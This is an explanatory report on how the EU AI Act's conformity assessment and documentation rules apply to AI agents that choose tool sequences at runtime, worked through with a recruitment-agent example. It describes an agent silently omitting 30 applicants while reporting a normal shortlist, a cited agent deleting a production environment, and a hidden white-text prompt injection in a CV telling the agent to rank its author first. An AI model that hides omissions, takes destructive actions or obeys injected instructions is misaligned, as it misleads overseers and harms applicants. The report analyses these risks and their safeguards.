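# AI agents that choose their own steps and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

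## How the EU assesses high-risk AI before sale, and how an agent chooses its steps

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives four levels, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, down to systems of minimal or no risk. High-risk systems sit just below the banned practices and include CV-sorting software for recruiters and credit scoring that can deny a person a loan. Before a high-risk system is sold or first used, it must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements.

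An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out using software tools, with little human approval. It chooses which tools to use, and in what order, only while it is running. Because this choice, called runtime composition, happens after the conformity assessment, the agent can carry out a sequence of actions that nobody described in the assessment.

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in professional activity. If a software firm sells an AI recruitment agent to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain built the agent for its own hiring, it would be both. The provider is responsible for the conformity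 assessment, which assesses the system for its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

### The product-safety model

The Act is structured as a product-safety law. It uses the New Legislative Framework, a set of common rules from 2008 that also underlies much EU law on products such as toys and lifts. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe the framework's two parts. A regulation sets up a system in which private bodies check products and a single accreditation body in each country checks the private bodies. A companion decision provides a template for product laws, with standard definitions and eight assessment modules, lettered A to H, that legislators can choose from. The Commission chose this framework for AI partly to avoid double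 testing. For example, an AI component in a medical device could go through the assessment that the device already needs.

The sequence starts with essential requirements, which the law states in general terms. In the AI Act, these are in Chapter III, Section 2, and cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They don't prescribe how to engineer the system, even where they require a specific result, such as Article 14's requirement that people can oversee it effectively.

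Harmonised standards fill that gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, write them at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

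The standards for AI are late. In April, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The others, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still confidential working drafts, due for completion in the last quarter of 2026. They also found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes at runtime. Providers of agents have therefore mostly had to rely on their own reading of the essential requirements.

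Once the system has passed its assessment, the provider still has paperwork to finish before it can sell. The online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists three steps:

- a written, machine-readable EU declaration of conformity for each system, which the provider keeps for ten years
- the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods, in digital form if the provider supplies the system digitally
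- registration in an EU database

Supervision continues after the sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs (post-market monitoring), following a plan in the technical documentation, and must report serious incidents. Market surveillance authorities can investigate a system and order it off the market. These later duties mostly serve to detect problems that have already occurred. The conformity assessment is the only one of these checks that takes place before anyone outside the company is exposed to the system.

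### Two routes to high-risk status

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published in May for consultation, follow the structure of Article 6.

The first route to high-risk status depends on product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and vehicles. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to narrow what counts as a safety component. AI that only serves convenience, user assistance, performance or automation no longer counts,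 unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise the second condition because it makes high-risk status depend on how the older law ranked the product, and that ranking may not reflect the danger AI adds. Their example is software made to order for a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. It can fall into the highest class of medical device because a wrong decision could kill. But the device rules exempt most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, and software exempted in this way does not count as high-risk by this route.

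Under the second route, Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is a use listed in Annex III, whatever technology it contains. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment without materially influencing the decision.

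Most business agents that become high-risk will do so by this second route. In Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy of agents, the recruitment agent clearly falls under the employment heading because it screens and ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. A customer-service agent is not ordinarily high-risk, but becomes so if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Most of these agents have much the same architecture, so their classification depends on the domain they work in, the actions they take and the people they affect.

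That makes the provider's written statement of intended purpose very important. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines to mean that intended purpose is decisive and that complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. Another firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), gives the same reading for combined systems, for which the draft uses AI agents as its example. It adds that a broad disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. The draft is not binding, but if that reading holds, a provider cannot split an agent into a harmless planner and a set of harmless tools and classify each separately.

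### Who carries out the assessment

"Conformity assessment" may suggest an outside inspector. For most Annex III systems there is none.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (employment, education, credit and others) | Internal control, Annex VI | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Annex VI or Annex VII if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
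| Annex I, Section A (medical devices, toys, lifts and others) | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Annex I, Section B (vehicles, aircraft, machinery and others) | The product law, once legislators have added AI requirements to it | Depends on the product law |

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the essential requirements, and checks that the design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. An AI recruitment agent can reach the market this way without anyone outside the company examining it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission can later move the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to third-party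 assessment, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under Annex VII it examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can demand further evidence or tests. For biometric systems this procedure is compulsory as long as no harmonised standard or common specification exists, so the delay in the standards has the side effect of sending all of those providers to a notified body. (Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

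Annex I products are more complicated because each product law has its own procedure. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that several common modules, including B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own two procedures. They were describing the Act before the Omnibus. The new Article 43(3) closes much of that gap by adding to the product procedure an assessment of the Article 17 quality management system and continuing surveillance of that system under Annex VII. A manufacturer may still assess its own product where the product law allows it, provided it has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

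An outside body will often return to audit how the provider of a medical agent handles monitoring and changes, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent audits itself. For agents, these return visits are arguably more useful than the first inspection, because an agent's later behaviour is the hard part to assess.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the recitals, the EU did this because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

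The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the essential requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Section 5, which contains Article 43 on conformity assessment. This makes little practical difference, because there is nothing to assess until the classification rules and requirements apply. As of December 2026, the Act has not yet obliged any provider to put a high-risk agent through a conformity assessment, so arguments about how one would turn out rest on the legal text and on comparison with other products.

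Under the transition rule in Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule matters particularly for agents because they can act in new ways without a design change. For example, a recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 may combine its tools differently every week. On the wording of the rule, it could go without a conformity assessment for as long as its provider leaves the design alone, even though its behaviour varies more than that of a conventional program that loses the exemption after a redesign.

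### How an agent chooses its steps

Nannini and colleagues identify five features of an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

A recruiter might ask an AI agent to shortlist five applicants for a warehouse manager's job and book their interviews. The agent consists of a large language model, a conventional program that runs it, and a tool catalogue, which documents the tools and permissions the agent may use. In this example, the catalogue lists an applicant database, a file converter, email and a calendar. The program gives the model the goal and a description of the tools, and the model generates a plan, which might be to fetch the applications, compare them with the job requirements, rank them and send invitations.

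The model then produces its first tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the surrounding program runs it and returns the result to the model as new input. Suppose the database returns 140 applications, and 30 of the CVs are scans that the agent cannot read. The plan does not cover this, so the model revises it. It might call the file converter, email the 30 applicants to ask for another copy, or rank the other 110 without them. The program executes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the goal as complete, reaches a limit or stops to ask a person.

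All three continuations use only tools from the catalogue and serve the stated goal, but the last one drops 30 people from the competition because of a file format.

In a program with a fixed workflow, a developer decides beforehand what happens to an unreadable CV. The developer may decide badly, or forget the case, so that the program stops with an error or silently skips the file. Either way, the code determines what happens, and an assessor can find that code and run it. In an agent, the model chooses what to do only when it encounters the unreadable CV, and it may choose differently the next time. An assessor cannot simply list all the possibilities either. With ten tools and eight calls in a row, there are 10⁸ (100 million) possible sequences of tools, before counting the different inputs each call can take. Most of those sequences are senseless and the agent will never produce them,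 but no one can tell from the list of tools which ones it will produce.

Conventional AI is not fully predictable either. A CV-scoring model also receives CVs that nobody tested it on, and its assessor also has to generalise from a sample. But the scoring model always produces a score, which a person or a fixed program then acts on. The agent acts by itself, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. Some agents wait for confirmation before every action, while others run from start to finish alone. If the agent had waited for confirmation, the recruiter would at least have had the chance to see the 30 scans.

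### "AI system" in the Act, and the missing "agent"

The Act defines "AI system" but not "agent". Nannini and colleagues think the omission is deliberate. In their view, legislators chose to regulate systems by function so that the law would not need a new definition for every new architecture.

On their reading, an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Such a system is machine-based and operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers agents whether or not they wait for confirmation. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which includes agents that accumulate memory or adjust to feedback, and the word "may" means that agents without this capacity also qualify. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, and the recruiter's instruction is an explicit objective. Its outputs "can influence physical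 or virtual environments". An agent that edits a database or sends an email fits this phrase directly, whereas applying it to a chatbot takes some interpretation. A provider therefore seems to have little room to argue that its agent falls outside the Act.

The Act regulates a general-purpose model separately from a system built on it, so the company that makes the language model inside an agent has different duties from the company that makes the agent. When these are separate companies, as they often are, the agent's provider has to vouch for a system whose most important part it did not build and cannot fully inspect. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

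Since July 2026, the Act has used the term "Agentic AI" once, in the new Annex XIV, without defining it. That annex lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess, and agents share the code for "other emerging AI technologies". The code has little practical effect because it matters only when a notified body takes part in the assessment. It does not apply to a recruitment agent assessed under internal control.

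### What an assessment made once has to vouch for

Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether the requirements "have been fulfilled". People rely on that demonstration after it is made. For a lift, this takes only a small inference, because the lift people ride in has the same design that the assessor examined. Wear, misuse and faulty installation can still cause accidents, and other rules deal with those.

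Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent completes its assessment in March, and the 30 unreadable CVs turn up in October. The provider hasn't changed the model, tools or instructions since then, but the agent takes a sequence of actions in October that nobody examined in March. The March evidence is about a documented system and a stated purpose. It can justify the claim that the system still meets the requirements in October only if it covers something that stayed the same while the sequences varied, and the provider must be able to say what that was.

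The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but it exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system determined in advance. Neither rule fits well when an agent chooses its steps at runtime, because choosing a new order of steps is how the product normally works.

Nannini and colleagues describe legal scholarship that sees agents as straining the Act's assumptions, particularly that a system's risk profile is static. They think the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers should begin by drawing up a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The text of the Act gives them some support, since it defines AI systems by autonomy and possible adaptiveness, and its drafters can hardly have assumed that every system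 repeats the same steps. A provider can also finish an inventory of actions before sale, whereas it cannot finish a list of the sequences in which an agent might take them. In the recruitment example, however, the inventory would have listed the database, the converter, the email account and the calendar, and it would still have been accurate when the agent passed over 30 applicants.

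## Documenting a recruitment agent that chooses its steps at runtime

Article 11 of the AI Act requires a provider to complete the technical documentation for a high-risk system before selling it, and Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Since the provider of a recruitment agent checks its own compliance, probably nobody will notice a gap in the documentation until the agent causes a problem.

### Twelve tools and 469 million sequences

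Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain a recruitment agent with 12 tools. The agent can query the applicant database, read CVs, convert scans into text, read the job description, search the web, open a web page, rank candidates, change an applicant's status, check a calendar, book an interview, draft an e-mail and send one. The agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI used to recruit and select people.

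The firm caps each run at eight tool calls. At every call the agent can pick any of the 12 tools, including one it has already used. That gives 12 possible runs of one call, 12² of two calls, and so on:

12 + 12² + 12³ + … + 12⁸ = 469,070,940

A test computer that tried one sequence per second would need almost 15 years, even without varying the inputs.

The firm could cut the number of possible sequences to 9,840 if its program offered the agent only three tools at any point, and the test computer would then finish in under three hours. But each sequence could still turn out differently with different CVs, and an agent with so little choice is close to being a fixed workflow. The limit of eight calls is also tight, and works only if the tools take CVs in batches. With 20 calls and the full set of tools, the total rises to about 4 × 10²¹.

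### Annex IV, item by item

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. These apply only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which gives a provider some room to adapt them to an agent. Much of the list is no harder to document for an agent than for payroll software: the provider's name, the version, the hardware, the user interface, the instructions for use, the record of past changes and a copy of the declaration of conformity.

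Point 1(b) requires the provider to describe how its system interacts with, or "can be used to interact with", outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The firm can name the applicant database, the mail server and the calendar, and say which of them the agent may only read and which it may change. The web is harder to document because the firm can name the search service but not the pages the agent will open, which might include an applicant's personal site or a news story about a stranger with the same name. The firm can still state a limit, for example that the agent searches for employers and qualifications and never for applicants' names, as long as its program enforces this.

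Point 2(b) requires the firm to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the expected output. The firm can describe the loop in which the model proposes a call and the surrounding program runs it, and can reproduce and explain its standing instructions to the model. It can't say why the model will convert a scan on one occasion and skip it on another. It also can't fully say what the agent optimises for. The firm may write that the agent looks for the five best-qualified applicants, but no formula in the design weighs reading every CV against finishing quickly. The firm learns how the model makes that trade-off by testing the model.

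Points 2(a), (c) and (d) cover third-party components, the architecture and the data. The firm can identify the language model and its version, and it can diagram every possible connection between the parts, but it can't show in advance which path the agent will take through them. For information about the model's training data, the firm depends on what the model's maker discloses.

Point 2(g) requires the firm to document its test procedures, data, metrics and any "potentially discriminatory impacts", and to include signed and dated test reports. The firm might write 2,000 mock vacancies that include difficult cases, such as scanned CVs, CVs in Polish, and pairs of identical CVs under different names. It runs each vacancy five times because the agent may act differently each time. It can report how often the agent lost an applicant or ranked identical CVs differently. The 10,000 runs cover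 at most 0.002% of the possible sequences, but this matters less than whether the mock vacancies resemble real ones. The firm cannot report what the agent does in situations unlike those tested.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of the quality management standard, is compatible with this kind of testing. It requires acceptance limits for test results, which may be numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures. It also requires test procedures that others can reproduce, in particular because the provider has set out the test conditions. A provider can reproduce those conditions even when the agent takes a different route each time.

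Under point 3, the provider describes the system's performance limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose. The provider has to measure whole runs of the agent, because figures for the separate tools don't show how well the agent performs overall. If every step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, an eight-step run would finish without a failure only about 92% of the time.

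Point 3 also requires the documentation to cover "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The firm can foresee that the agent will drop an applicant whose file it cannot read, or send a rejection to the wrong address. Harm from a combination of harmless steps is more difficult to foresee. For example, the agent might open a web page to check that a former employer exists, find that the page names the applicant as a trade union representative, and then rank the candidates with that page still in its working text. Both calls were within its permissions, and a list of each tool's risks would probably miss the outcome. The Act limits the duty to what is foreseeable, but a firm that knows its agent can combine tools freely can hardly limit its assessment to individual tools.

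The other entries in Annex IV mostly refer to duties set elsewhere in the Act. Point 2(f), on pre-determined changes, applies only if the provider plans to change the agent.

### Risk management, instructions, oversight and accuracy

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can start from a harm, such as losing an applicant, and work back to the tools that could cause it, so it does not need a list of the sequences of steps the agent might take.

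Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines beforehand. This suits an agent well, but the firm has to set the threshold itself. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. One firm might tolerate losing one applicant in 1,000 and a competitor one in 50, and both could in principle have followed the procedure.

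The supermarket's recruiters learn about the agent's limits from the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires. These must include the accuracy the provider declares, the known circumstances that can create risks and, where appropriate, specifications for input data. The provider might write that the agent accepts only CVs with readable text. Scanned CVs would then be outside the specification, but applicants never see the instructions and will keep sending them. The provider would still have to deal with scanned CVs under Article 9, which also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

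Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. With a scoring model, explaining the score may be enough. A recruiter who uses an agent also needs to know what it did before it ranked anyone, such as which applications it read and which web pages it opened. The firm can't describe this in advance, but it can show the recruiter the log of each run.

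Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, with measures in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. They must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. A recruiter can reverse a ranking but not a rejection e-mail that has already been sent, so the firm can hold outgoing mail in a queue until a recruiter releases it. It can document the queue as an oversight measure that works whichever steps the agent chose before writing the e-mail.

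Omissions that the agent doesn't report need a different measure. When the agent skips the 30 scanned CVs, the recruiter still gets a normal-looking shortlist of five. The recruiter can't detect the omission by reviewing the shortlist unless the screen also shows that 140 people applied and the agent ranked 110.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, proposes a stricter standard. For every consequential action, the system would have to record a decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, along with the reason. The post infers this rule from Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14 read together, but the Act does not state it explicitly. The rule still seems workable for this agent because only a few of its 12 tools directly affect applicants: those for ranking, changing a status, booking an interview and sending an e-mail. If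 recruiters also had to approve every database query, they would soon approve them without checking.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the life cycle. An agent that takes two different routes to the same shortlist is arguably consistent. If the five names on the shortlist change from run to run, the firm has a problem, which it can detect before sale by repeating its tests. Those tests can't detect behavioural drift, where the agent's behaviour shifts months later without an update.

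CVs are also a security risk, because strangers write them. An applicant could hide a line of white text on a white page that instructs the agent to put this candidate first. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard, calls this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes. The web search tool exposes the agent to the same attack from any page it opens. The firm cannot promise that the model will ignore every such instruction, but it can limit the damage by enforcing permissions outside the model, which Nannini and colleagues treat as a cybersecurity challenge specific to agents. For example, if the surrounding program blocks mail to unknown addresses, hidden text in a CV cannot remove that block.

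### Each workflow, or the rules that generate workflows

How much of this a provider needs depends on what the documentation must cover. The Act can be read as requiring a description of each workflow (the sequence of steps from input to result) or of the rules and limits that generate the workflows, such as the tool catalogue, the permissions, the standing instructions and the checks in the surrounding program.

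The workflow reading has some support. Annex IV repeatedly requires "detailed" descriptions, and point 2(c) requires an explanation of how software components "build on or feed into each other". "It depends on the run" is a poor answer to an assessor who asks how the web search feeds into the ranking. The draft quality management standard also requires the provider's list of requirements for its system to be complete and unambiguous. Finally, a check before sale is less useful if it leaves out much of what the product will do.

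But Annex IV never mentions workflows or sequences of actions. It requires providers to describe the system's *general* logic and *foreseeable* unintended outcomes, and a provider that had to examine every sequence would have little need for Article 9's probabilistic thresholds. The workflow reading would also bar nearly every agent from use in the high-risk areas. If legislators had wanted that, they would presumably have listed agents among the banned practices in Article 5.

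The rules reading fits the text better, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), also supports it. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". An authority investigating the recruitment agent would compare the log with those boundaries and would not need a list of approved sequences of steps.

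However, the rules reading only helps if the rules exclude some sequences. A tool catalogue alone permits all 469,070,940, including those that lose applicants. An instruction to treat every applicant fairly isn't much better, because the model may not follow it. The surrounding program could instead block the ranking tool until every application has readable text or a recruiter has released it. The agent then couldn't rank 110 applicants and silently omit the other 30, whatever order it works in. The firm can document this rule in one sentence, and an assessor can test it by trying to get round it.

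A check like this cannot enforce every requirement. No program can block a ranking tool whenever the ranking would be unfair, because it would first need a way to determine which ranking is fair. The firm's only evidence of fairness is its test results, and it should describe their limits in the documentation.

### The critics' case and the reply

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, a Tech Policy Press article, that the Act was drafted before highly capable agents emerged and falls short in practice when applied to them. They cite incidents such as one in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. They group the Act's shortcomings under performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

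On performance, they object that measuring accuracy requires a standard for judging an output right or wrong. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, where no single output is correct. Shortlisting has the same problem, because the firm can count interviews booked in the wrong slot but has no agreed list of the five best applicants. Point 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate, so the firm could choose and justify other measures, such as the share of applications the agent read or how often it agreed with a panel of recruiters. The critics still have a point, because each firm can pick the metrics on which its own agent does well.

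They are less convincing when they say the Act's robustness rules focus narrowly on technical redundancy and miss subtler failures, such as objectives that gradually shift. Article 15 gives redundancy as one possible means of achieving robustness, and its main rule covers errors and inconsistencies more broadly, including those that arise from interaction with people and other systems.

They also say the list of attacks that providers must guard against, such as data poisoning, doesn't reflect prompt injection. The list does include inputs designed to make a model err, a category that arguably covers the white text in a CV. The draft cybersecurity standard removes some doubt by defining both direct and indirect prompt injection and including a clause on threats to generative models.

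The privacy objection applies to the recruitment agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the data governance rules assume a finite dataset that exists before deployment, whereas agents keep taking in new information. A web page that the agent opens after sale is not part of any dataset the firm examined beforehand, and Annex IV requires only "specifications on input data, as appropriate". EU data protection law still applies to the page, but the documentation required by the AI Act doesn't record it.

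On equity, they note that the Act does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment for private employment systems. The supermarket chain can therefore let the agent help decide who gets an interview without doing this assessment.

Their last objection is that Article 14 treats stopping an agent as straightforward. An agent that acts faster than any person and takes irreversible steps may have no safe state to return to. They also think the article relies too much on human attention and too little on infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. The point about logging seems overstated, since Article 12 separately requires automatic logs. For irreversible steps, a mail queue works for a recruitment agent because nobody minds if a rejection arrives an hour late, but an agent that has to act within milliseconds can't delay its actions this way.

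The usual reply is that the Act is technology-neutral and already covers agents. The European Commission takes this position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, calling the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", but adds that its considerations are "only preliminary". Staes-Polet (2025) had already reached the same conclusion in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*.

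Gardhouse and Oueslati, who like Staes-Polet come from the think tank The Future Society, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, so this reply doesn't address their objection. They doubt that a provider can tell what compliance looks like. Technology neutrality means that the firm has to document its agent, but it leaves open which metrics to use and how many mock vacancies are enough. For high-risk systems, they want harmonised standards on how people can oversee autonomous agents, how providers should manage data that agents collect continuously, and how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

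The Commission could also act without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, it may amend Annex IV by delegated act "in light of technical progress". It could, for instance, require every agent provider to include a tool catalogue with permissions.

### What the harmonised standards contain so far

In April, most of the standards were still confidential drafts. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality management standard, the first in support of the Act. The others have gone out for comment or are still in development. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that the planned standard 18229 now has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight.

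| Standard | Subject | Latest public status | Relevant to agents in the public text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published July 2026 | Verifiable requirements and acceptance limits for tests (2025 draft) |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Out for comment; German period ended 11 November 2026 | Provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk |
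| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Out for comment since 28 May 2026 | Logs must show operation within the intended purpose |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (Article 13) | In development, July 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Out for comment; German period ended 7 October 2026 | Headings on reversal, safe states and infeasible intervention |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15(5)) | Out for comment since 7 May 2026 | Direct and indirect prompt injection |

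Nannini and colleagues found no draft that uses "agent" as a separate category among those they examined. They report that the risk management draft does require providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its risks.

The logging draft may be unexpectedly useful. CEN-CENELEC defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, and notes that events can form a sequence or causal chain. If an applicant should have received a rank but didn't, the missing rank would therefore count as an event. The firm still has to decide which events its agent logs, but it could not easily argue that a missing rank is nothing to record.

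On human oversight, the table of contents published by the German standards institute, DIN (2026), has a heading on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and others on overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati worry about these situations, so the drafters have at least recognised the problem.

Their question about accuracy and robustness looks less likely to get an early answer. In January 2026, the number 18229-2 was used for a draft on those two subjects. By July it was used for transparency, and Luxembourg's list of major European drafts contained no general standard for accuracy and robustness, only narrower ones such as evaluation methods for computer vision.

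Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* page, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits it for reference in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists EN 18286 as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October 2026. The presumption would cover the firm's quality management but not the agent's accuracy or oversight. If a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail.

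The remaining draft standards may be published before 2 December 2027, when the obligations for the recruitment agent begin to apply. The catalogue entries give publication dates of 12 January 2027 for cybersecurity and 30 May 2027 for logging. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed delayed drafts to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. If a draft skips the vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will start only after publishing the first, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). So if someone used this year's enquiry to ask for test methods suited to agents, the firm may have to complete its documentation before those methods are published.

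## New tools, new models and retraining: when a change requires a new assessment

The software firm will probably change its recruitment agent after the first sale, because customers will want more tools, a better language model will come out, and the ranking tool will need newer data. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only if such a change is a "substantial modification", as defined in Article 3(23). The definition fits deliberate changes like these better than changes in behaviour that occur without an update.

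### The definition, element by element

A change is a substantial modification if it meets four conditions:

- It is a change to the AI system.
- It comes after the system's placing on the market or first use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the essential requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

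Under the first condition, whether a new sequence of tool calls is a substantial modification depends on what the technical documentation has to describe. When the agent calls its 12 tools in an order nobody has seen before, its model, tools, permissions and standing instructions are still the ones in the documentation. If the documentation has to describe the rules that generate workflows, nothing in the system has changed, and composing a workflow at runtime cannot by itself be a substantial modification. If it has to describe each workflow, every new sequence is arguably an unforeseen change, and the firm might have to reassess its agent several times a day, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

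The timing is usually obvious, but testing on real users can make it unclear. Suppose the firm sends one live vacancy in twenty to a version with a new model and compares the results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. Only deployment would trigger the rules on substantial modification. The Act exempts development work before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

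Commentators differ slightly on whether a change of purpose counts as substantial if the provider planned it. Schnurr applies the "not foreseen or planned" condition to changes of purpose as well as to changes that affect compliance. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats any change to the assessed purpose as substantial and mentions planning only for changes that affect compliance. The difference rarely matters in practice, because a purpose the provider had planned and assessed would already be part of the intended purpose.

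### The consequence and the exemption

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if nobody sells it on and the current customer keeps using it. Recital 128 describes the modified system as "a new AI system". A customer who made the change may also become the provider.

For the recruitment agent, the firm would again assess its own system, but it might not have to repeat the whole assessment. The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules, does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. Most of the firm's earlier test results remain useful if it replaces the file converter, but few do if it replaces the language model, which chooses every step.

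Recital 128 is broader than Article 3(23). The article covers a change through which compliance "is affected", while the recital covers one that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so the firm can't be sure whether a possible effect on compliance is enough to require a new assessment.

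Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that adjusts its rankings to recruiters' corrections might therefore qualify, but one whose model stays fixed until the firm installs another probably doesn't.

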